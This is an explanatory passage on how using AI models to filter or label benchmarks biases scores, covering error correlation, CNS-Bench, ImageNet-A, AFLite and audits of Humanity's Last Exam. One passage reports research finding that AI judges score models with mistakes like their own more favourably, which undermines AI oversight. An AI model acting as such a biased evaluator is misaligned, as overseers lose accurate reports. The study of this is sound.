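"Agreement" here means that both are right or both are wrong. If the two have equal error rates, *κ* equals *ρ*. On line drawings made from photographs, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had an error consistency of 0.793, although one has 121 layers and the other 18.

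Geirhos and colleagues also compared networks with people, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average consistency between ResNet-50 and a person was 0.068, compared with 0.331 between two people and 0.711 between ResNet-50 and another network. On such pictures, false rejections by the other network would bias ResNet-50's score heavily, while false rejections by a person would barely bias it. This difference is probably larger than in most benchmarks, because setting shape against texture separates people from networks unusually well. With black silhouettes, the consistency between people and networks was higher, and it rose with the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

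#### Choosing a filter model with different training

If the overlap comes from similar training, a filter model trained differently should cause less bias. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested this with 82 models. They compared ResNet-50 with increasingly different models, keeping nearly all between 74% and 78% accuracy so that accuracy could not explain the result. Retraining the same network from a new random start changed its errors least. Changing the architecture, then the training objective, and finally the training data made the errors progressively less alike.

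The model that differed most from ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which, like CLIP, was trained on a large collection of web images and their captions. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly and ALIGN 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. Combining them helped this much because each was often right where the other was wrong. This supports using a model such as CLIP to filter a benchmark for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

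Evaluating CLIP on that benchmark calls for caution, because the same result suggests that a CLIP filter should share more errors with CLIP than with ResNet-50. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 did better on nature. A CLIP filter may therefore reject more valid pictures of animals than of tools, which would change the mix of subjects in the benchmark.

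### Overlapping errors in language models

For language benchmarks, filtering with another company's model seems to reduce the bias only a little. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models from nine developers. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.528 for models from the same developer and 0.459 for models from different ones. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380.

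The overlap can be even larger for the strongest models. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested models on classifying passages from financial documents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra were equally accurate, and both failed on 27 of the 43 passages that at least one of them got wrong. Each therefore failed on 35 of the 483 passages, or 7.2%. If a builder kept only the passages that one model got right, the other would fail on 8 of the remaining 448, which would cut its error rate by three-quarters, to 1.8%. Some of the shared failures may come from ambiguous passages, which the *FinGREAT* analysis does not rule out.

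*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives a smaller but more direct test of switching model families. Among the models used as judges, a Gemma model from Google and a larger Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than any other pair of different models, including two Qwen models of different sizes. A benchmark builder should therefore measure how much models' errors overlap rather than infer it from who developed them.

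If the filter and the evaluated model both have a true error rate of 20%, these correlations would have the following effects:

| Filter model and evaluated model | Correlation of errors | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair of ImageNet classifiers | about 0.6 | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, on line drawings | 0.79 | 4% |
| A person and ResNet-50, on conflicting shape and texture | 0.07 | 19% |
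| Language models from different developers, easier questions | 0.46 | 11% |
| Language models from different developers, harder questions | 0.38 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, on financial passages | 0.75 | 5% |

These are estimates of scale, since real pairs differ in accuracy and the correlations may include some faulty items.

Errors also seem to become more alike as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. They extended error consistency to count two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and to account for the probability each model assigns to each answer. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this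 trend.

#### When the model also decides what is correct

Some builders go further and let a model correct the labels or mark the answers, so it also matters whether two models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. Random choice would have given 13% and 33%.

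If a model's answers are used as labels, any model that repeats its mistakes is marked correct. Kim and colleagues scored models against another model's answers and compared these scores with the models' true accuracy. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues found a related bias when nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

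#### Filtering with several models

A committee of models reduces the bias only if its members fail on different items. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the answers of 15 models to legal questions. Assuming that all the questions are valid, they show what three filtering rules would do:

| Rule for keeping a question | Valid questions rejected |
|---|---|
| The majority answer is right | 15.7% |
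| The best single model is right | 9.5% |
| At least one model is right | 1.6% |

The majority vote rejects more valid questions than the best model would alone. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so even broad agreement against a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. The most lenient rule rejects very few valid questions, but it keeps an invalid one whenever any of the 15 models matches the faulty label.

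The same thing happens with questions about pictures. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 vision-language models, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family. On 2.5% of the questions, the majority outvoted the best model's correct answer, largely because models in the same family shared errors.

Even the lenient rule discards the hardest items. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was about 2%. A builder who relies only on these correlations will therefore underestimate how many hard items a large committee rejects.

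Discarding an item only when the models are confident may not help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models failed on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. With so few questions, the evidence is only suggestive.

### Cleaning generated pictures with CLIP

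These problems arise in CNS-Bench, a benchmark by Dünkel and colleagues. The researchers generated the benchmark's images with Stable Diffusion, after adjusting the model to make its images of each class look more like ImageNet's.

They used 100 classes and 14 kinds of change, including cartoon and tattoo styles as well as snow, fog and sandstorms. They trained a separate adapter, an add-on to the generator, for each combination of class and change. A number called the scale sets the adapter's strength, from 0 for no change to 2.5 for the most severe. They kept the adapter off for the first quarter of generation so that the layout of the scene stayed roughly the same. Each series of six pictures therefore shows one scene under, for example, increasingly heavy snow. They generated 50 series for each combination.

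#### The hand-labelled set

For the labelled set, Dünkel and colleagues generated 4,000 series, half with snow and half in cartoon style. They first dropped a series if CLIP rated its unchanged picture a poor match for the class name, or if a classifier got that picture wrong. This left 2,966 series.

To save labelling time, they accepted the easy pictures automatically. A picture passed if a classifier built on DINOv2 and at least one of three ImageNet-trained classifiers got it right, and its CLIP similarity to the class name was high enough. Two students labelled each of the roughly 2,700 remaining pictures as "class", "partial class properties" or "not class". A picture counted as out-of-class if either student chose "not class".

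#### Two filters compared

The usual CLIP filter computes the cosine between CLIP's embedding of a picture and its embedding of the text "A picture of a" followed by the class name. It discards the picture if the cosine is too low. This is a weakness for generated pictures, because a cartoon saxophone may match the plain description less well than a photograph does, even if anyone can recognise it.

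Dünkel and colleagues combined this score with three others:

- the match between the picture and a description that also names the change, such as "in snow"
- the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the changed and unchanged pictures
- the same similarity according to DINOv2

Each of the four scores has a threshold, set so that the score alone would catch more than 90% of the out-of-class pictures. The combined filter discards a picture if two of the four scores fall below their thresholds.

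| Filter | Out-of-class pictures removed | Valid pictures removed | All pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text match | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four scores combined | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The last column also shows how common out-of-class pictures were. The CLIP filter was right about 90% of the out-of-class pictures and 64% of the valid ones, so its overall accuracy could be 65% only if nearly all the pictures were valid. Allowing for rounding, at most about 8% were out of class. Even if 8% were, the combined filter, which was the better one, would discard more valid pictures (about 11 in every 100 pictures) than out-of-class ones (about 7).

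Dünkel and colleagues also measured ResNet-50's accuracy at each severity on different versions of the set. Without filtering, accuracy was much lower because the out-of-class pictures counted as errors. With the CLIP filter, accuracy fell too little as severity increased because the filter had removed many of the hard pictures. The combined filter gave an accuracy curve close to that for the hand-labelled pictures. This is good evidence that, for ResNet-50, the combined filter causes less bias than the CLIP filter.

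However, the hand-labelled curve is an imperfect reference. The 1,034 series dropped at the start included any whose unaltered picture a classifier had got wrong, and people never reviewed them. Some of these pictures were presumably valid but hard, so the reference leaves out the same kind of picture that a filter tends to reject.

#### More losses at higher severity

The labelling process also shows how the number of false rejections grows with severity. At each scale, Dünkel and colleagues counted the pictures that passed automatically and the total after people had reviewed the rest. The difference is the number of valid pictures that the automatic step alone would have lost.

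| Scale | Passed automatically | Valid after human review | Restored by people | Share of valid pictures that would have been lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,929 | 2,955 | 26 | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 2,813 | 2,906 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 2,479 | 2,740 | 261 | 9.5% |
| 2.0 | 2,143 | 2,498 | 355 | 14.2% |
| 2.5 | 1,729 | 2,110 | 381 | 18.1% |

In the automatic step of the labelling, which used ImageNet-trained classifiers, the share lost is about 20 times as large at the severe end as at the mild end. Like that step, the combined filter that screened the final benchmark relies on CLIP and DINOv2, so it probably loses more valid pictures at high severity too, but Dünkel and colleagues report only its overall rate of 12%.

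When a classifier removes more of the valid pictures as severity increases, models appear to handle severe changes better than they do. Suppose a model fails on 5% of all valid pictures at scale 0.5 and 30% at scale 2.5, but on 80% of the valid pictures the classifier would remove. On the pictures that remain, it would fail on 4.3% at scale 0.5 and 19.0% at scale 2.5. The measured increase in the failure rate would be about 15 points instead of 25.

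A reviewer who looked only at mildly changed pictures could easily miss the problem, because the automatic filter rejected very few of them. At scale 0.5, it rejected 37 pictures and people restored 26, so most of the rejections were mistakes. At scale 2.5, it rejected 1,237 and people restored 381. Its rejections were more often correct at the larger scale, but it also rejected far more valid pictures.

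#### From the filter to the final benchmark

Dünkel and colleagues score models only on series in which all six pictures pass the filter. This keeps the scenes the same at every severity, so a change in the score cannot come from a change in the mix of scenes. But one false rejection at scale 2.5 also removes the five milder pictures. Of the 70,000 series they generated, 32,028 remained, or 46%.

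Some of the missing series contained pictures that were out of class, but many others were probably valid. If the filter falsely rejected 12% of valid pictures independently at each of the five changed scales, it would lose 47% of the fully valid series. Rejections within a series are likely to cluster, so the real loss is smaller, but probably still well above 12%.

Filtering may raise scores even on unaltered pictures. ResNet-50 classified 74% of these correctly in an early test without filtering and 91% in the final benchmark, though the two tests may differ in the version of ResNet-50 and the choice of classes. The increase also combines the proper removal of failed pictures with the loss of hard ones, and only human labels could separate the two.

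Dünkel and colleagues had people check 300 randomly chosen pictures from the finished benchmark, and three were out of class. This error rate of about 1% is low for generated pictures, and it means few of the remaining failures come from invalid items. The check did not cover the valid pictures that the filter had rejected.

### Does the filter favour CLIP and DINOv2?

The findings of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues support the decision to keep ImageNet-trained models out of the combined filter, and the ResNet-50 curve suggests that this worked for at least one ImageNet-trained classifier. But the benchmark also scores more than a dozen CLIP and DINOv2 models, and the exclusion could have the opposite effect for them.

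CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name that matches it best, so it is likely to get a picture wrong if the picture matches its own class name poorly. The filter uses the text scores to discard such pictures, and the other two scores to discard pictures whose CLIP or DINOv2 embeddings have moved far from those of the unchanged version. A classifier built on DINOv2 changes its answer when the DINOv2 embeddings move. The filter should therefore tend to keep pictures on which CLIP and DINOv2 are stable, but this is an inference, and Dünkel and colleagues do not measure it.

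Their results are at least compatible with it. They summarise each model's robustness by how much its errors increase with severity, relative to the increase for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The ten models with the lowest values all belong to the CLIP or DINOv2 families. A large CLIP model has the lowest, 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the best model outside the two families and 0.95 for ResNet-50. At the highest severity, the large CLIP model loses 5 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 18.

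Much of that lead is probably real. CLIP also had by far the smallest drops on the video benchmarks of Shankar and colleagues, which people had screened. A rough calculation suggests that the filter is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Suppose CLIP would fail on 60% of the valid pictures that the filter rejects and ResNet-50 on 40%. If the filter rejects 12% of valid pictures and both models score the same on the kept ones, it would add 2.4 points more to CLIP's accuracy than to ResNet-50's. If removing whole series raises the share of valid pictures lost to 30%, the advantage would be 6 points. That is less than the 13-point difference between their drops, but enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

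Dünkel and colleagues address the issue only in general terms. They acknowledge in the dataset's documentation that filtering with pre-trained models can contribute to bias, but do not name the models that might benefit. They also note that biases in CLIP's training data can affect the generated pictures. Their comparison with human labels is the right kind of evidence, but they report it only for ResNet-50, the sort of model that the filter was designed not to favour. They did not release all the rejected pictures, so other researchers cannot simply score CLIP on the missing ones.

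Repeating the comparison with CLIP and DINOv2 models on the hand-labelled pictures would be a useful first test. It would probably underestimate the bias, because CLIP had already helped choose which series entered the labelled set. To get an unbiased reference, people would have to label a random sample of pictures drawn before any model had filtered them.

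## What happens when only items a model gets wrong are kept

An adversarial filter keeps the items that a cleaning filter would discard, so it lowers the scores of models that share the filter model's mistakes. The covariance between an item being kept and a model getting it wrong changes from negative to positive, so the measured error rate is too high instead of too low.

Suppose again that a pool holds 1,000 valid pictures and the filter model gets 200 of them wrong, but the builder now keeps only those 200.

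| | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Errors shared with the filter model | Correct on the 200 kept | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Model B | 80% | 60 | 140 | 70% |
| Model C | 70% | 60 | 140 | 70% |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but model A scores 11 points higher than model B after the cleaning filter and 45 points lower after the adversarial filter. Model C makes 50% more errors than model A but scores nearly three times as high on the adversarially filtered set, because its errors overlap with the filter model's only as much as they would by chance.

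When the filter model and the evaluated model have the same error rate *e*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the result is again simple:

accuracy on kept items = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *ρ*)

The true accuracy is 1 − *e*, so the filter multiplies it by 1 − *ρ*. A model keeps its true score if its errors are unrelated to the filter model's, but it scores zero if it makes exactly the same errors, whatever its true accuracy.

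### ImageNet-A

The best-known image benchmark of this kind is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. It contains 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes that should be easy to tell apart, because they considered mistaking a Persian cat for a candle a worse error than confusing two breeds of terrier.

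The benchmark's builders downloaded pictures from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife photos. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each picture. The builders dropped a picture if any crop produced the right class, or if either classifier gave the right class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear pictures that belonged to only one class.

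For dragonflies, the builders started with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80. The students could have picked hundreds more with more time, so the 1,372 they left out were not necessarily faulty.

The students' review was essential because a picture with the wrong label nearly always passes a filter that selects errors. But the students could only remove bad pictures from ResNet-50's failures. They never saw the 72,488 dragonfly pictures that the filter had already dropped, so they could not restore any. Even if all 80 pictures are perfect photographs of dragonflies, they measure a model's accuracy only on dragonfly photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong.

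A newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on ImageNet's own pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students would score about 90% on ImageNet-A, so nearly all of the drop comes from pictures that people can recognise. However, the drop is so large mostly because of how the pictures were selected. A classifier that was right on 99% of the dragonfly pictures would still get about 800 wrong, and a benchmark builder could pick 80 clear ones from those and report an accuracy near zero.

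### How quickly later models catch up

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers on ImageNet-A, among other test sets, and found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy changed sharply at about 76% on ImageNet, which is ResNet-50's accuracy. Classifiers below that level scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-v2, whose images were not selected by model error, each extra point on ImageNet came with only about one more.

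The scores near chance are lower than overlapping errors alone would produce. By the formula above, two classifiers with 76% accuracy and a typical error correlation of 0.6 would score about 30% on each other's mistakes. Scores on ImageNet-A are probably so much lower because its filter was so strict. A similar classifier might correctly label a picture that ResNet-50 only narrowly got wrong, but the 15% rule and the ten crops removed most of those pictures.

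By early 2021, scores had already risen substantially. ResNet-152, a larger classifier of the same type, reached 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a newer design with a different architecture), reached 28.2%. Taori and colleagues found a steep slope, which suggests that later models scored much higher. They conclude that an adversarial filter does not necessarily produce a harder test in the long run. The initial drop in accuracy is larger than on other test sets, but new models close it faster.

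A similar case in language is SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. Its builders used models to filter out easy choices. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. About two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

Taori and colleagues take this as further evidence that adversarial filters can create tests that are hard only for one class of existing models. But BERT was a large advance in general. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, recall that the organisers of another language benchmark had to exclude most of the submitted tasks because BERT already did as well as crowdworkers on them. Either the filter or BERT's general improvement could therefore explain why SWAG was solved so quickly. The bend in the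 ImageNet-A results is stronger evidence for the filter's effect, because it falls exactly at the filter model.

### AFLite with 18 different filter models

ImageNet-A used one kind of filter model, so it can't show what would have happened with another. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared filter models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four English-language datasets with each of 18 language models, then scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

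In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters and included several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

#### The procedure

The filter was AFLite, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had introduced to remove items that a model can solve too easily. It does not use the filter model's answers directly. Instead, it tests whether very simple classifiers can get the answer from the filter model's features, the numbers with which the model represents a piece of text. Phang and colleagues adapted it to filter a test set as follows:

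1. Fine-tune the filter model on a small part of the training data (10% for MNLI and SNLI, 5,000 items for the other two), then use it to convert every other item into features.
2. Split the remaining training items at random. Train a simple classifier on the features of one part, and have it predict the labels of the other part and of all the test items. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions made for it.
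4. Remove every test item whose score reaches a set threshold, along with a limited number of the most predictable training items.
5. Go back to step 2 with what is left, and stop when a round finds too few predictable training items or the training set reaches its target size.

With a threshold of 0.75, for example, the filter would remove a test item that 80 out of 100 simple classifiers got right, but an item that 60 got right would stay for the next round.

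The original AFLite filters all the data together before it is split into training and test items, whereas in the adapted version the test items never influence the classifiers used to filter them. The adapted version also sets no limit on how many test items can be removed in one round, and in most cases the first round removed more than half. Phang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the filtering three times each and averaged the results. They trained the evaluated models separately from the ones that supplied the features.

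#### Scores and rankings

When a stronger model did the filtering, nearly all the evaluated models scored lower on the items that remained. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the whole MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after the strongest DeBERTa model filtered it. Guessing among MNLI's three answers gives about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less and mostly stayed well above chance.

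The few weakest models were an exception. On three of the datasets, they did slightly better when a stronger model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter model then leaves mostly items that break those rules, and other weak models do worse than guessing on them. A stronger filter model gets those items right and removes them.

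The ranking of the models depended on which of them did the filtering. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filter models changed the ranking drastically. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the filter model.

Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the set that the same pretrained model had filtered. Every model fell several places except the weakest ones, which had no room to fall, and no model rose.

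The same penalty seems to appear when people write the test items. For ANLI, crowdworkers wrote items intended to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. Most models scored at chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. A model that had learned nothing about the task would do better, so RoBERTa-Large's score on those rounds doesn't measure its ability.

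#### Could the rankings just be noisy?

Phang and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the unstable rankings. If a strong filter removes every item that models can solve, they will all be guessing on the rest, and their order will be random. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores converged to a range of about 35% to 45%. With eighteen models spread over ten points, the average gap between neighboring models is 0.6 points. On 1,000 remaining items, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 40% could easily be off by three points in either direction, enough to move it past several others.

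Luck is a good explanation for much of the reshuffling. The ranking on the full test set was also uncertain, since the top six models on MNLI were within 1.2 points of one another. But luck does not explain why no model rose in the ranking on its own filtered set, because it would have moved some of them up. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the choice of filter model biases the comparison.

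#### Items on which people disagreed

The filter also selected items with doubtful labels. When the MNLI and SNLI test items were collected, five people labelled each one, and the builders kept an item if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filter model, the lower the average agreement on the remaining items. The items removed in the first round had high agreement regardless of the filter model.

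When only the items a model gets wrong are kept, it can be unclear whether they are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Ambiguous items can come to dominate the filtered set. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found about 20% of the items in several datasets to be significantly ambiguous. If a filter model got half of the ambiguous items and 5% of the clear ones wrong in such a dataset, ambiguous items would make up about 71% of the items kept.

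Phang and colleagues argue that items annotators disagree on can still be useful, but shouldn't be scored against a single right answer. If three people out of five say that one sentence follows from another, a benchmark could test how well the model predicts that split. That requires more votes per item than most datasets have.

The models in this study are small and old by 2026 standards, so the exact figures won't carry over to current models. The mechanism should still apply because it depends only on how much the models' errors overlap, and that overlap seems to have grown as models have improved.

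### A harder test or just a different one?

The main argument for adversarial filtering is that a test is no longer very useful once every model passes it. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl point out that a benchmark needs far more items to detect the smaller rise. Discarding the easy items takes little effort and concentrates the test on items where models still differ.

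Supporters of filtering can also point out that the failures carry over to models that had no part in the selection. DenseNet-121 scored around 2% on ImageNet-A, although the builders had used only ResNet-50 to select the images. DeiT-base, which has a different design, still got nearly three-quarters of them wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues note that, by contrast, artificial pixel changes that fool one model mostly fool only others of the same family. They conclude that image classifiers share weaknesses that ordinary tests don't reveal.

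Many of the pictures show recognisable kinds of mistake. Classifiers associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, so they gave the wrong answer when one appeared without the other. A model can rely on such shortcuts and still do well on an ordinary test, where hummingbirds and feeders mostly appear together. AFLite is meant to address the same problem in text, and Phang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained on its output do better on other datasets. However, that evidence is about training data, and a filter that improves training data does not necessarily produce a fair test.

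ImageNet-A also showed that some methods that seemed to improve robustness did so only narrowly. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks had greatly improved accuracy on artificially corrupted images, but it improved accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points.

Bowman and Dahl accept that the old tests are too easy, but they argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A new model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the filter model or just by making different ones, because the test excludes items that only the new model gets wrong. Model C in the example above would gain from making different errors. Developers could aim for this by avoiding any data that the filter model was trained on.

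Another objection is that the filter removes whole skills from the test. If the filter model handles negation well, few items about negation will remain, and a later model that handles it badly will lose almost no points. Filtering on errors removes items the model gets right through skill along with those it gets right through shortcuts.

The objection seems right about rankings, and the results of Phang and colleagues support it (Bowman co-wrote both papers). It is less damaging if a builder only wants to show that a weakness exists. Eighty clear photographs of dragonflies that many classifiers get wrong are good evidence of a weakness, however the builder found them, but poor evidence of how common it is or which classifier it affects least. A robustness benchmark normally reports an accuracy drop and a ranking, and this kind of selection distorts both.

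Bowman and Dahl suggest using adversarial methods in a separate competition and an ordinary benchmark for regular testing. The competition's organisers would measure how hard it is to find valid items that each of several systems gets wrong. Every system would face items chosen against it, so none would gain from being unlike a particular filter model.

### Possible repairs

#### Several filter models

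One remedy is to filter with a varied group of models, so that the test is not aimed at any one of them. The result depends on how the builder combines them.

If an item is kept only when every model in a group gets it wrong, each of those models will score close to zero, and models outside the group will still have an advantage. This rule also makes mislabelled items more likely to be kept, as Guo's study of ImageNet showed.

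If one failure is enough to keep an item, the penalty on each model is smaller and fewer items will be faulty, but the test will be easier. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a rule of this kind for *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. It is close to a robustness test because it measures whether a model answers correctly and consistently across repeated runs and closely related versions of a task.

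The benchmark's builders ran five models four times each on every candidate task and kept the task if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If every model had an independent 1% chance of error on each attempt, a task would still be kept 18% of the time. The filter therefore removed only tasks that the models almost always get right. The top five models answer 96% to 98% of the finished benchmark correctly on a single attempt. Their average falls to 85.8% when they must answer every task in a related group correctly every time, which leaves room to compare them.

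A builder could also filter the pool separately with each model and average the scores over the resulting sets. With 18 filter models, only one of the 18 sets would be built from a given model's own errors, though sets filtered by its close relatives would also put it at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues suggest groups of filter models and weighting but tested neither. They warn that using a group takes much more computation and would not solve the problem of doubtful labels, because filtering with each model they tried raised the share of such labels.

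#### Difficulty measured on people

The other remedy is to let people's answers decide which items are hard, so that no model influences the selection. For images, a builder could use viewing times like those Mayo and colleagues measured. A benchmark of the pictures that people take longest to recognise would be hard enough to separate models without penalising any for resembling a model used for filtering.

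Having people measure how difficult each picture is costs more than running a model, since Mayo and colleagues needed about 40 answers per picture. ImageNet-v2 suggests that the builder would also need one group of people to select the pictures and another to measure their difficulty.

A more serious limitation for robustness is that people and models find different things hard. The most informative items are those that people find easy and models get wrong, such as a clear photograph of a dragonfly or a few steaming mugs. Selecting items that people find hard would leave most of these out. It therefore seems better to sort items by human difficulty than to select them by it. If the builder keeps valid items at every difficulty level and reports accuracy for each level, readers can see when a model fails on easy pictures, and nobody has to look for its failures in advance.

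### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the most prominent recent benchmark to use an adversarial filter, and other researchers have since rechecked many of its answers, so it is a good case for studying what such a filter lets through. It tests expert knowledge rather than robustness. Its questions do not come in original and changed versions, so it does not measure an accuracy drop.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* in a paper of the same name. It was a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI. According to the project's results page, published by Scale Labs, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question went forward only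 if the models did no better than guessing.

The experts made more than 70,000 submissions, and about 13,000 passed. The organisers and reviewers with graduate degrees then chose 2,700 public questions and a further private set. After a public search for errors and the removal of questions that a web search could easily answer, the organisers settled on 2,500 in April 2025.

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. The score is low mainly because only questions that passed the screen were kept. More than four-fifths of the submissions had failed it, normally because at least one model could answer them, so the models of the time could handle a large share of the questions experts thought might be too hard for them.

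Like other adversarial filters, the screening also favoured faulty items, because even an easy question could pass if its recorded answer was wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong recorded answers and all of these passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to the reviewers, who would then have to find them.

#### What the audits found

The reviewers seem to have missed many faulty answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a 2026 physics study, examined 99 of the exam's text-only questions, all requiring several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the recorded answer was wrong or physically impossible.

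Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved, mostly because they lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. Some corrections changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scoring. Most of the faulty answers were incorrect rather than vague or incomplete.

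In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One of the questions is what share of the words would be accepted if the same model were used for both. The recorded answer was less than 1, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows directly from the decoding method and is the answer a good model would probably give.

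They then scored several leading models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

| Model | All questions: original | All questions: corrected version | Changed questions: original | Changed questions: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
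| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed. For most of the models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have had a fault that required such a change. The corrections did not change the models' ranking, but they reduced Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9.

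The table also suggests that some of the faulty questions were easy. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the changed questions once they were corrected, but by the same arithmetic only about 40% on the others. This would happen if easy questions had passed the screen because their reference answers were wrong, but there are two other possible reasons. The second group includes the unresolved questions, some of which probably have wrong reference answers too. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to help find and repair faults, so the corrections may lean towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on both groups.

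#### The refined versions

Faults on this scale limit how high a model can score. The best models in the table matched the recorded answer on a fifth of the faulty questions. A model that did the same and answered every sound question correctly would score about 79% on the original exam. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the original exam may have little room left to distinguish between better models.

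The organisers have anticipated this. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling, a version that the Center for AI Safety has corrected with outside experts over the past year and last released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

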